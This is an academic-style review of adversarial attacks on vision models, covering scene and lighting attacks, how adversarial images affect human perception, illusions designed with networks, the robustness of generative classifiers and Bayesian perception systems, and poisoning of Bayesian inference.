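Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, fed rendered images to AlexNet and ResNet-34, two networks that label objects. They took 233 images that both networks labelled correctly, then tried to change the label by adjusting either the pixels or a physical property of the scene. No pixel value could change by more than 18 levels out of 255. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

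| What the optimiser changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Changing surface directions worked almost as well as changing pixels because the two attacks are nearly the same. The scene description had a separate surface direction for every pixel, so the optimiser could alter the shading at one point without affecting its neighbours. The resulting map of directions might not match any solid object. Attacks that changed the light or material, which affect many pixels at once, usually failed.

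In a second experiment, with the more realistic renderer Blender, the optimiser could adjust only 14 numbers, which described the light and the object's position, rotation and colour. It fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6. Pixel changes fooled AlexNet on 99 of the images and ResNet-34 on all 102.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reproduce their pixel attacks by changing the scene. For AlexNet, the changed scene still produced the wrong label in only 8 cases, and the network usually returned to the right one. A better renderer or optimiser might have succeeded more often. In principle, an object with the right speckles painted on it would produce the altered image exactly, so the distinction between pixel attacks and scene attacks depends on how much freedom the scene description allows. The eraser program allows very little, with one colour for all erasers of a kind and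 one light for the whole scene.

Lighting can be a more effective attack than these figures suggest. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a faster renderer for matte objects under distant light, and put limits on the light and shape instead of on pixel changes. They described the light with 49 numbers per colour channel, so it could vary only gradually with direction. Under the optimised light, the network ResNet-101 labelled a T-shirt as a miniskirt. Moving points on the surface of a banana made the network label it a slug with 91% confidence. They also reshaped a model of a jaguar so that the network labelled it a cat from one side and a dog from the other.

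These scenes transferred to other networks. Of 5,000 scenes optimised against a ResNet, those with altered lighting fooled four other networks 44% to 81% of the time, and those with altered shapes 40% to 71%. The effect of altered shapes depended heavily on the viewpoint. After optimisation from five views, altered lighting fooled the network from 64% of new views, but altered shapes from only 3.6%. The stacked tables also depend on the viewpoint, since raising the camera reveals the gap between them.

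The networks also had difficulty with unusual light in real photographs. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges under patterns of light from a projector, and a network with ordinary training labelled only 4.6% of the photographs correctly. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to its training raised this to 40.4%, and adding images with adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%.

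In *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), Li, who later worked with Chandra on the perceptual puzzles, attacked the neural network VGG16 using a renderer that handles shadows and indirect light. The scene was a stop sign with 2,256 adjustable parameters, including the camera, the sun's position and the points that make up the sign's surface. After five adjustment steps, the network's top prediction was "handrail". After 23, neither "street sign" nor "traffic light" was among its top five predictions. Li doesn't present this as a reliable way to attack networks, because computer-generated scenes differ statistically from photographs.

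The loss in this attack was the network's score for those two labels. As with the giant tables, a low loss can result from either a misleading picture of a sign or a picture that no longer shows one. For example, the loss would also be low if the camera turned away from the sign or the light went out, and then people wouldn't see a stop sign either.

Most later attacks change the patterns on surfaces. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 24 papers on attacks, of which 15 alter textures, seven alter shapes, five alter an object's pose and one alters the camera. Only two, the papers by Zeng and Liu, alter the light. The erasers and faces both depend on light, so few papers have studied the network attacks most similar to them. The tables cause errors in judging distance, and the survey found only one attack that does this to a network.

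Altering an object's texture is much like a pixel attack applied to the object's surface. *AdvScene* (2026) continues this line of work by inserting an optimised patch into a 3D reconstruction of a real scene. The rendered patch's effect on a classifier was closer to the physical patch's effect than a flat overlay's was. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't measure what people see.

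### People as referees

The main experiments by Zeng, Liu and Li used only networks or pixel measurements to evaluate adversarial examples. Zeng and colleagues define "perceptibility", for example, as the average size of the pixel changes. The survey sorts attacks by their goal, what they alter and whether they work physically, but not by their effect on people.

An attacker has little reason to fool people, because people's labels usually serve as the correct answers. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for attacks that can change an image by any amount, by requiring that people still give the altered image its original label. This definition excludes pictures that mislead people as well as the network, which are the kind Chandra and colleagues wanted.

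Fazlija and colleagues did test people, but on a different question. They asked 346 participants whether images from six attacks looked modified. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. However, someone can notice that a photograph of a dog has strange colours and still see a dog. An eraser scene, by contrast, may mislead even though nobody has retouched the image.

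In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out that a network's mistake doesn't have to be defined as a departure from human judgement, since under that definition nobody could make an adversarial example for people. In their own experiment, though, they used the label people had given the original photograph as the correct answer. Fooling people who have unlimited time would, they say, require a better source of truth than human labels, and a scene with known parameters provides one.

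### Do images that fool networks affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that ten networks all made the same mistake, such as labelling a cat as a dog. They expected changes that fool many networks to be more likely to fool people. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges to imitate the eye. The changes were large enough to see, at 32 levels out of 255. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what each photograph showed.

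In some trials, neither answer was right. A participant might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the intended answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. General damage to the image wouldn't have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

When the correct answer was one of the choices, people made more mistakes on altered photographs than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the same alteration was added upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. The difference between the upright and upside-down alterations was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The paper reports most results as significance levels, which indicate that there is an effect but not its size.

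The brief exposure made the effect easier to measure, because people were already making mistakes on the original photographs. The experiment doesn't show that the effect disappears after 70 milliseconds. The only check on longer viewing used one altered photograph of a spider. Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, while 13 survey respondents who could look for longer were more accurate.

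*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes later experiments that used much smaller changes. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for example of a vase. A network labelled one copy "cat" and the other "truck". When asked which picture was more cat-like, people chose the one labelled "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. They typically felt that their choice was arbitrary.

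This kind of test can detect very weak influences. With 1,000 independent choices, a rate of 54% would be clearly above chance, even though the alteration would have changed only a few choices in every hundred. People also still saw a vase, whereas they would have seen a cat in the kind of illusion that Chandra and colleagues wanted.

How strongly adversarial changes to an image affect people depends on the network used to compute them. In *adversarial training*, developers repeatedly attack a network while it is learning and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images, which produces what is called a robust network. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that small changes computed from ordinary networks didn't affect human perception, whereas those computed from robust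 networks disrupted it strongly. The finding for ordinary networks seems to conflict with the result for the cat-like vase, but asking people to choose between two nearly identical pictures can reveal an effect too weak to change how they classify either one.

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the difference. The paper studies networks that predict activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Ordinary networks predicted this activity about equally well, but small image changes that disrupted one network's predictions often had little effect on another's. Changes computed from robust networks transferred better and altered the images in more meaningful ways. A change that doesn't work on a second network seems unlikely to work on a brain. The study didn't test whether the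 changes affect what people see, but proposes this for future experiments.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

If robust networks respond to some of the same features as people, they might also draw the boundaries between categories in the same places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with *controversial stimuli*, which are images optimised to make two models disagree. They took two robust networks, $f$ and $g$, assigned them different categories, $A$ and $B$, and searched for an image $x$ that minimises

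$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

This loss approaches zero only if $f$ is nearly certain of $A$ and $g$ is nearly certain of $B$.

The optimiser adjusted 130 numbers that a generative adversarial network (GAN) turned into a picture, instead of editing pixels or a scene. A GAN learns to produce images that resemble its training photographs, so the results contained object-like forms rather than the meaningless patterns that a search over pixels often produces. The search needed no gradients; it tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones.

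Reznik and colleagues used four robust networks, which make six pairs, and eight categories, including lion, golden retriever and race car. They had three images for each combination of networks and categories, 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two assigned categories and rating their confidence, so each image received ten judgements.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's response 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each network's prediction was right only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it. The networks did no better when all ten people agreed (45.3% to 54.5%) or when people said they were certain (48.0% to 52.6%).

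The two target networks for each image give opposite answers, so each human response agrees with exactly one of them. The four networks' results (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) therefore had to average 50%, but any one network could have been far from that average. If one had predicted people as well as other people do, at about 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

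The near-chance figures show that none of the four networks is noticeably closer to people than the others. They also show that these networks can be wrong about images clear to people, since one of the two must be wrong whenever everyone agrees. An analysis that took confidence into account found a weak match with people for two of the networks, both convolutional, but it was still far below the match between people.

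### Why networks that weren't targeted did better

Each of the four networks agreed with people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on images designed to make the other three disagree. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time.

Suppose people see a lion in one of the images. The search succeeded because one of its two target networks has a fault that makes it classify the image as a race car. A third network will make this mistake only if it has the same fault, which the search didn't select for. Otherwise, it will classify the image as a lion, as people do.

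The 17 additional networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and individual people agreed with the majority about 88% of the time when their own answer counted towards it. If the networks' mistakes don't depend on how divided people are, these figures suggest that the networks gave the majority's answer to roughly 73% of the images and made the same mistake as the faulty target network on the other 27%.

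Many of the faults are therefore specific to one network, but networks also share some that people don't have. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time, while a network and a person agreed 67.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 networks agreed with people more often. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when the pixels of a real photograph change slightly, in this case by up to 4 levels out of 255. It doesn't directly teach the network where to put the boundary between "lion" and "race car" for pictures far from any real photograph.

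A search against a single Bayesian model also tends to find scenes that exploit faults specific to that model. A designer could instead search for scenes that mislead several Bayesian models with different renderers and samplers, as Elsayed and colleagues did with ten networks. A scene that misleads all of the models is less likely to depend on a fault in one.

Unlike the erasers, the controversial images don't depict real objects, so they have no true category, and a network is "wrong" only if it disagrees with people. The experiment can therefore show that networks and people classify images differently, but not that people make the same mistakes as networks.

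### Illusions designed with networks

Networks that restore images have predicted human mistakes better than networks that label images. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a restoration network to design pictures in which two identical grey squares look different. A generator produced the backgrounds, and a second network checked that they resembled real textures. The restoration network, a small one trained to remove blur and noise, stood in for the viewer. If its restored image made one square lighter than the other, the picture counted as an illusion, and the generator learned to increase the difference.

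Ten people viewed 50 pictures chosen at random from those the small network had counted as illusions. They could say which square was lighter or that they saw no difference.

| Viewer model used to design the pictures | Intended square looked lighter | No difference | Other square looked lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration network | 67.8% | 24.0% | 8.2% |
| ODOG | 71.2% | 21.6% | 7.2% |

With the restoration network, when observers named one square as lighter, they chose the intended one 89% of the time. The squares were identical, so these observers were making the same error as the network. This is better evidence of transfer than Chandra and colleagues have for any of their still pictures. The researchers who used the network knew the true answer, predicted the direction of the error and didn't choose the pictures by hand, but they tested only ten observers.

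ODOG is a hand-built model of human vision that uses filters rather than Bayesian inference. Its slightly higher figure doesn't show that it is the better model. Gomez-Villa and colleagues warn against comparing the two because they had to balance a strong illusion against a varied background by hand.

The success of both models suggests that fairly simple image processing is enough for this type of illusion. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues dropped the requirement for realistic backgrounds, the search kept producing new variants of a textbook illusion, in which a square looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. The method has no representation of distance or solid shape, so it couldn't have designed the tables.

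Wei and colleagues used networks to create disagreement between people, which was also the purpose of the erasers. They guided a diffusion model towards handwritten digits that were ambiguous to a network or that two networks labelled differently. After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers to almost 20,000 of these pictures. People gave mixed answers to more than half of the pictures. For about 80% of the pictures, at least four out of five answers were one of the two intended digits.

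The networks were poor at predicting which of these pictures people would disagree about. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and the variety of people's answers was only 0.08. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

Wei and colleagues then tried to predict differences between individuals. Eighteen people each judged 500 pictures, and the researchers adjusted a separate network to fit each person's answers. For 18 pairs of these people, they generated new digits that the two personal networks classified differently, and showed them to both people. The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than they had with the pictures from the first session. When they did split, each person gave the predicted digit about 12 points more often.

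This is close to the experiment outlined for Ann and Ben, but with a personal network instead of a measured prior. It shows that researchers can learn enough about someone in one session to slightly influence what that person reports in the next. But an ambiguous digit has no true value, so neither person is mistaken. A personal network also doesn't explain why the two people differ, whereas a prior on lighting would make a prediction researchers could test by changing the light.

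A network may respond to an illusion internally without showing it in its output. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) examined six networks that remove noise from images and three that label them. The pictures contained two regions of the same colour that look different to people. All six denoising networks responded differently to the two regions at some internal layer, with at least a medium-sized effect. The effect was weaker in the labelling networks.

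For some grey patterns, the activity in one denoising network correlated with a standard model of human brightness perception, at 0.78 in the best-matching layer. The average correlation was about zero for 35 colour illusions, which are outside that model's scope. These results compare the network with a model of human vision, so they don't directly show that its responses match people's judgements.

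When Ranka and Chopra copied a network's illusion-related activity into its processing of a matching picture without the illusion, the output pixels didn't measurably change. An optimiser that scored only the output of such a network could therefore miss the effect. The small restoration network of 2019 did show the illusion in its output, so whether the effect reaches the output may depend on the network.

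The denoising networks in this study had very different architectures, which suggests that the training task matters more than the architecture. To remove noise well, a network has to learn what images usually look like. This gives it something like a prior, but over images rather than scenes.

### Does the viewer model have to be Bayesian?

Chandra and colleagues were right about networks that label objects. Images that fool these networks can influence people's choices, but there is little evidence that people make the same mistake when they can look properly. Reznik and colleagues' results extend this conclusion to robust networks, which had seemed the most promising alternative. The grey squares, which predate the 2022 paper by three years, show that it doesn't hold for networks in general.

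A network could even learn to give the eraser model's own answers. Suppose a designer uses the eraser program to generate millions of scenes and trains a network $f$ to report the true colour $c$ from the image $x$, with a penalty equal to the squared error. For any image, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2 \mid x\big] = \lVert f(x)-\hat c(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat c(x)-c\rVert^2 \mid x\big]$$

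where $\hat c(x)$ is the posterior mean. The network can't affect the second term, so the best it can do is return $\hat c(x)$, the same number that Chandra and colleagues' loss uses. A perfect network of this kind would be fooled by exactly the same erasers.

A real network would only approximate the posterior mean, and would do so best for images common in its training data. The scenes that fool a Bayesian model most are rare ones that produce common images, so the network should learn those errors well. But an optimiser searching for the largest error could move towards unusual images, where the network's outputs might be almost arbitrary. This concern is consistent with an experiment by Egger, Siegel and colleagues, in which full inverse rendering matched people better than a single-pass network did on unusual images of faces.

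That experiment compared both kinds of observer on one task but didn't optimise images against either. Reznik and colleagues mention another comparison, in which classifiers that model how each category looks predicted people's answers to controversial images of digits and small objects better than ordinary networks did. But those classifiers don't infer a scene.

Researchers could use the erasers for a direct test by optimising scenes against the Bayesian program, a network trained on the program's scenes, and a network trained to name the colours of objects in photographs. All three searches would use the same renderer, loss and limits on the scenes. A second set of searches would start from ordinary eraser images and edit their pixels instead. The same people would then report the eraser colours in all the pictures.

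If people made the errors predicted by the program as often as those predicted by the network trained on its scenes, the prior and the renderer would matter more than the method of inference. If scenes optimised against the photograph network misled people just as often, even the eraser program's prior would be unnecessary. If edited scenes misled people regardless of which observer the researchers had attacked, but edited pixels never did, the advantage of the 2022 method would come from searching over scenes rather than from its Bayesian observer.

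## Are perception systems built on generative models harder to attack?

A generative model of vision has to account for the whole image, so faint speckles that no plausible scene would produce should have little effect on what it infers. This is a good reason to expect such models to resist attacks that alter pixels, but they have no such protection against a real scene that happens to look like a more common one.

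### Why a faint pattern should fail

Suppose scene $A$ produced the image, an attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the pixels, and the only rival explanation is scene $B$. With Gaussian pixel noise and equal priors, the model prefers $B$ if its rendering is closer to the altered image:

$$\lVert R(A)+\delta-R(B)\rVert < \lVert\delta\rVert$$

The smallest pattern that achieves this moves the image halfway from one rendering to the other, so

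$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert R(A)-R(B)\rVert$$

Any part of the pattern perpendicular to the direction from $R(A)$ to $R(B)$ worsens the fit of both scenes equally, so it doesn't affect which one fits better. If the renderings differ by 0.2 in each of 1,000 pixels, the attacker has to change all of those pixels by 0.1 in the right direction to make $B$ fit as well as $A$. A pattern limited to 0.02 per pixel can make only a fifth of that change.

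By the same formula, the protection disappears when two scenes produce identical images, because the right-hand side is then zero. For example, a grey eraser under a warm lamp can produce the same image as a tan eraser in white light. The designer of an adversarial scene then doesn't need to add any pattern, because the choice between the two explanations depends only on the prior.

The protection also depends on limiting what the scene description can express. Zeng and colleagues gave their scenes a separate surface direction for every pixel, which is enough freedom for some "scene" to fit almost any speckle pattern.

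### Generative classifiers under attack

Most tests of this argument use classifiers rather than models that infer a full scene. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, and then chooses a label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{label}\mid x) \;\propto\; p(x\mid \text{label})\;p(\text{label})$$

An ordinary network computes the left-hand side directly, without having to estimate how probable the image is. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers that replace the scene with a hidden code of 64 or 128 numbers and the renderer with a neural network. A second network proposes ten random codes for each image and label, and the classifier averages over them to estimate the likelihood.

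The experiments used handwritten digits and photographs of either an airplane or a frog. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust design tested, in which one hidden code generates both the image and the label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the change within a limit. MIM does the same with momentum.

| What the attacker can use | Attack | Digits, changes up to 0.3 | Photographs, changes up to 0.1 |
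|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own gradients (white-box) | PGD | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| | MIM | 5.0% | 37.6% |
| Its training data and output probabilities (grey-box) | PGD | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| | MIM | 40.9% | 75.7% |
| Only the labels it returns (black-box) | PGD | 66.8% | 79.5% |
| | MIM | 59.9% | 78.4% |

The generative designs generally withstood larger changes than comparable classifiers that predict the label directly. But the classifier was still far from secure on digits, since an attack cut its accuracy from more than 98% to 5%.

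When Li and colleagues used an attack that searches for small changes, many of the successful attempts produced digits that looked ambiguous, partway between the old digit and the new one. In those cases the attacker had to change what the picture shows, much as the formula for two scenes would predict.

They also added detectors, one of which rejects any image to which the model assigns a low probability. With a threshold that rejects 5% of normal training images, this detector worked on digits once the changes reached 0.3. On the photographs it missed changes of 0.1, even though people could see them. The model scored photographs by pixel-by-pixel error, which may be a poor measure of how natural a picture looks.

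This weakness also limited accuracy. On the full set of ten photographic categories, two of the generative classifiers got fewer than half of the unaltered images right, while an ordinary network scored 93.6%. Li and colleagues raised accuracy to about 90% by applying the generative model to the ordinary network's internal features instead of the pixels, and this combination was more robust than the network alone. But it weakens the original argument, because an attacker can still change the features with faint speckles.

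Larger generators have since solved much of the accuracy problem. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned the image generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti into classifiers. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, they added noise to it, prompted the model to restore it as "a bad photo of a dog", repeated this for every other category, and picked the category whose restoration was closest to the original.

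The tests used 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures, such as silhouettes, sketches and blurred photographs, which 90 people had also classified. Imagen got 71% right and Stable Diffusion 69%, close to human accuracy, though a very large conventional network reached 80%. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Imagen classified it by shape in 99% of the decisions that matched either, compared with 96% for people. Imagen was also the model whose errors most often fell on the same pictures as people's errors. It scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the large network scored 0.26. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

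Nobody chose these distortions to fool the generators, so the results don't measure resistance to an attacker. A classifier can do well on every blurred photograph in a collection and still fail on a blur that an optimiser would find.

Other defences use a diffusion model to prepare the input for a separate network. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness for a classifier that takes a diffusion model's internal features as input and was not trained on attacked images. Purification uses the diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network processes it. According to *DRIFT* (2025), purification remains vulnerable if the attacker includes the cleaning step when optimising the attack.

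### Robust, or just hard to differentiate?

An attack can fail because no small change would fool the system, or because the attacker's gradients were wrong. Only the first kind of failure shows that the system is robust.

Li and colleagues checked for misleading gradients by comparing the white-box attacks with attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients. If the gradients had been misleading, the other attacks should have done better, but they did worse. One of them, SPSA, estimates gradients by making small random changes to the image and observing the classifier's outputs. On digits, the design in the table had 79% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 30% under PGD in the same test.

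This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grey-box and black-box attackers optimised their images against a conventional network trained to imitate the classifier. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial images transfer poorly between generative and conventional classifiers, so these attacks would probably have failed whether or not the gradients were good. SPSA avoids this problem by estimating gradients from the classifier's own outputs, but the estimates are noisy because the classifier draws new random codes each time it runs.

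The gap between PGD and MIM is another warning. Both follow the same gradients, but adding momentum cut the accuracy on digits from 31% to 5%. Momentum averages the gradients of successive steps, so it may have helped by reducing random noise that kept PGD from finding the right direction. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) explains that the usual advice for attacking a randomised classifier is to target its expected prediction. If the true slope is 1 and a single random draw estimates it with an error of about 10, the attacker learns almost nothing from one draw, but averaging 400 draws reduces the error to about 0.5.

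Li and colleagues tried an attack that accounted for both the random codes and the detector. It evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often. They also describe a generative classifier by Schott and others that resisted attacks on the same digits. That classifier needed thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for every combination of image and label, so an attacker might fail against it simply because the gradient takes so much computation.

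An attacker would face the same difficulties with sampling-based vision models. Automatic differentiation gives the wrong slope for a sampler with accept/reject steps, and a careless attacker could mistake the failed attack for robustness. A competent attacker would need the techniques that Chandra and colleagues used to design illusions and those that Arya and colleagues later developed. Li and colleagues ran all of these attacks on their own classifiers and don't claim that the classifiers would resist every attack.

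### Even the best classifier can be fragile

Richardson and Weiss (2020) showed in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* that an attacker with perfect gradients may be able to fool even a classifier with a perfect model of the images by making a small change. Whether this works depends on how the classes are distributed.

A small example with a single number shows why. Let $x$ be the strength of some texture in a picture, positive or negative. For smooth walls, $x$ follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. For rough walls, it also centres on 0, but the standard deviation is 1. If both kinds of wall are equally common, the best possible classifier says "smooth" whenever the narrow curve is higher:

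$$\frac{1}{0.01}\,e^{-x^2/(2\cdot 0.01^2)} > e^{-x^2/2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |x| < 0.030$$

This classifier is right about 98.7% of the time, and no other rule does better. But an attacker can make it label any smooth wall as rough by changing $x$ by at most about 0.03, much less than the ordinary variation among rough walls. If both classes instead had a standard deviation of 0.01 and centres 1 apart, the boundary would lie halfway between the centres, and the attacker would need a change of about 0.5.

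Richardson and Weiss proved general versions of both cases. If the classes vary by equally small amounts around well-separated centres, the best classifier resists almost any change smaller than half the distance between them, however many pixels the image has. If one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies in every direction, nearly every image in the narrow class lies close to the boundary between the classes.

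They then built artificial sets of face images from known distributions, so they could compute the best classifier exactly. To make a distribution asymmetric, they added a broad component for outliers to each class. In the asymmetric version, an almost invisible change, averaging 0.9 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), was enough to switch the classifier's answer between male and female. In the symmetric version it took an average of 3.3, and the faces looked clearly different.

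Conventional networks were fragile even where the best classifier was not. For smiling faces in the symmetric data, the average change needed to fool the best classifier was 3.14, compared with only 0.86 for a trained network, and using up to a million training images didn't help. A support vector machine with a suitable kernel reached 2.23 on the same data, so some of the networks' fragility comes from training and is avoidable.

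Whether these changes cause errors depends on how an error is defined. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two artificial problems in which the best classifier is never wrong about an unaltered image. The label depends on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5 in one problem, and on whether the average of all pixels is above 0.5 in the other. If an attacker can change every pixel by 0.05, about 10% of images are vulnerable in the first problem, compared with at least 96% in the second for small colour images with 3,072 values. But the attacker changes the true label along with the classifier's answer, so these count as errors only because the definition keeps the original label.

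*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if its correct label stays the same. Under that definition, the best classifier can have adversarial examples only among images outside the support of the data distribution. But the textbook defines the correct label as the most probable one for the image. A model that mistakes a grey eraser under a warm lamp for a tan one is therefore correct if tan is the more probable label for that image. A perception system could have no adversarial examples in the textbook's sense and still misread every rare scene that produces a common image.

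### 3DP3 and Bayes3D

Two working systems come closer than these classifiers to inferring a whole scene. One, *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021), infers the position and orientation of household objects from a colour image and a depth image, which records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. It learns each object's shape from as few as five depth images, and its prior encodes that objects often rest flat on one another. A neural network can supply a first guess, which a sampler then revises by rendering candidate scenes and comparing them with the depth image.

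On 2,949 real images, 3DP3 located a bowl to within half a centimetre 93% of the time, compared with 50% for DenseFusion, the neural network that supplied its initial estimate. 3DP3 was more accurate than DenseFusion on most objects, but about 20 times slower. A harder test used 2,000 synthetic images of objects that were alone, stacked, partly outside the frame or partly hidden. 3DP3 located a soup can in a stack to within a centimetre 89% of the time, compared with 28% and 6% for two neural systems.

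Its likelihood limits the damage from bad measurements by allowing any depth reading to be an outlier. Suppose the visible space is one cubic metre, with 10,000 rendered points, a matching radius of half a centimetre and a 10% outlier rate (invented but plausible numbers). A wildly wrong reading then makes a scene about 1,700 times less likely than a reading that matches one rendered point would. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, a reading that is off by 50 centimetres would reduce the likelihood by a factor of $e^{5000}$. An attacker who controls only a few readings therefore has little influence.

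The matching rule would also hinder a gradient attack. A reading counts as a match only if it falls within the radius, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. An attack that failed for this reason would not show whether 3DP3 is robust. The attacker could smooth the rule or use a search that needs no gradients.

*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) made this approach fast enough for a robot. It scores thousands of candidate scenes in parallel, first coarsely and then in detail, and can track a camera at more than 100 frames per second at low resolution. When a mug's handle is out of sight, the system's posterior correctly spreads over all the orientations that would hide the handle.

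The Bayes3D researchers trained a neural network to tell a hammer from a dumbbell partly hidden behind a box. Bayes3D needed far less data to match the network, and it did equally well after the researchers shifted the objects away from the positions used in training. In another test with 19 objects and heavily corrupted depth images, a version of Bayes3D that assumed little noise made more mistakes than one that inferred the amount of noise from the image.

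These tests all measure robustness to difficult views, unfamiliar positions and noise. Neither paper's main experiments include an attacker who optimises the scene or the image, so their good results don't show whether perception systems built on generative models are harder to attack.

The depth camera rules out some illusions. The coloured light that hides an eraser's true colour has no effect on a depth image, and a large table far away no longer matches a small one nearby. A designer would have to exploit what the depth image leaves undetermined. Bayes3D, for example, assumes that every object touches the table, so an object on a hidden stand has no correct explanation in the model. The system might then infer an unusually high level of noise, which could serve as a warning.

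### When a trained network does the inference

Sampling is slow, so researchers often train a network on simulated scenes to produce the posterior directly, much as a network could learn the eraser model's answers. This is called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. Such a network can be badly wrong on images unlike those it trained on.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, show this in a problem with a known answer. Ten unknown numbers each have a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the observer sees each with added noise of the same size. If all ten observations are near 2, the correct estimate for each unknown is about 1, give or take 0.7. The trained network failed completely and reported almost no uncertainty. Observations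 this far from the centre aren't very rare, since about 3% of the simulated training examples would be at least as far out. An optimiser searching for confidently wrong answers would soon find inputs like these, and people would have no reason to make the same error.

Glöckler and colleagues had already studied deliberate attacks on such networks in 2023. Their defence, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, adds a penalty during training that trades some accuracy for robustness.

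Mishra and colleagues propose a defence that aims to avoid this trade-off. Bayes' rule implies that

$$p(x) = \frac{p(x\mid s)\,p(s)}{p(s\mid x)}$$

has the same value for every scene $s$. If a network supplies a wrong posterior for the denominator, the ratio varies from scene to scene. For the thermometer reading of 100 degrees, the correct estimate was 95.86. A network that answered 100 with the right uncertainty would make the ratio fall by a factor of about 140 between those two temperatures. The training penalises this variation on real observations, whose true parameters can be unknown. In the ten-number problem, the penalty kept the estimates nearly exact for observations well beyond all the training data. The researchers tested unusual observations, though, and not ones that an attacker had optimised.

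A vision system with a renderer could compute the same ratio for each new image and switch to a slower sampler when the ratio varies too much. This would detect when a network departs from Bayes' rule, but not when an adversarial scene fools exact inference, because the correct posterior then favors the wrong answer.

In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) present a method that gives less weight to extreme observations, which guarantees that a few outliers can't move the answer arbitrarily far. They say earlier methods for amortised inference, including the one by Glöckler and colleagues, lack such a guarantee. In one example, 10% of the data were outliers, which badly distorted the standard method's results but not theirs. The guarantee applies to datasets with many separate observations, and it would do little for a single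 image in which nothing is extreme.

### Corrupting the data instead of the image

All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, which alter what a finished system observes. Poisoning attacks instead alter the data the system learns from. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) showed that an attacker can steer a Bayesian posterior towards a chosen distribution just by deleting some genuine observations and repeating others. The attacker in the study knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and limits the number of changes to avoid detection.

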